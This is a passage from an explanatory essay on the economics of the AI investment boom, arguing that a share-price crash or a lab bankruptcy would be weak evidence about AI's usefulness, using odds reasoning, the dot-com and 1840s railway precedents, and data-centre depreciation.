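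Conversely, hyperscalers might earn an excellent return from AI that chooses advertisements, answers routine questions and helps programmers, while agents remain very poor at open-ended projects. Bernstein and Cummings would then be wrong about repayment, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that AI changes most work slowly. Investors need revenue to exceed costs, and customers will often pay enough for a tool that needs supervision.

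A lab's bankruptcy would also be ambiguous. Anthropic could fail because customers found its models useless, or because it had committed to buying too much compute while a rival offered something better. The first cause would be evidence against the technology's usefulness, while the second would count against Anthropic's planning, since the rival's sales would be evidence that customers still wanted the technology.

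### What a crash would and wouldn't prove

A fall in share prices is an especially poor test of the technology because many things can cause one. Suppose a crash within three years has an 80% chance if AI proves disappointing, and a 50% chance if it proves very useful but investors have paid too much. A crash would multiply the odds of disappointment by only 1.6. The absence of a crash would be stronger evidence with these numbers, since it would multiply the odds of usefulness by 2.5.

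The telecom and internet boom of the late 1990s shows how far a technology's success can diverge from its investors' returns. Cisco's shares fell by 80% and Amazon's by 94%, according to Advisor Perspectives, but the internet kept spreading. The share prices were a very poor guide to the internet's future, and investors who bought Cisco in early 2000 because they correctly expected the internet to succeed would have lost money for many years.

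Railway shares also collapsed after Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, but passengers kept using the lines. Such losses would matter more in the AI boom because it is larger. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American data centres to absorb 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways took. But the size of the investment is evidence of how much investors could lose, not of whether the technology works.

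Bankruptcy can even make an asset more useful by lowering the price at which its owner can profit. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will bring in $1.2 billion a year, after running costs, for six years. That totals $7.2 billion, so the builder can't recover its investment. If the builder goes bankrupt at the start and someone else buys the centre for $4 billion, the new owner can keep it running, charge customers less and still profit.

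Railway lines and buried cables can serve for decades, but about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that may be outdated within a few years. This weakens the comparison optimists sometimes draw with that history to suggest that an AI crash would at least leave cheap infrastructure behind. The buildings and power connections would last, but a buyer who waited three years for demand to recover might have to replace most of the rest.

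After a crash, how much AI people use at prices that cover its running costs would be much better evidence than the share price. If use kept growing, the failure would look mainly financial. If customers left even as prices fell towards the cost of electricity and upkeep, the technology itself would be in doubt. Slower progress in the following years would be harder to interpret, because a crash would remove much of the funding for research.
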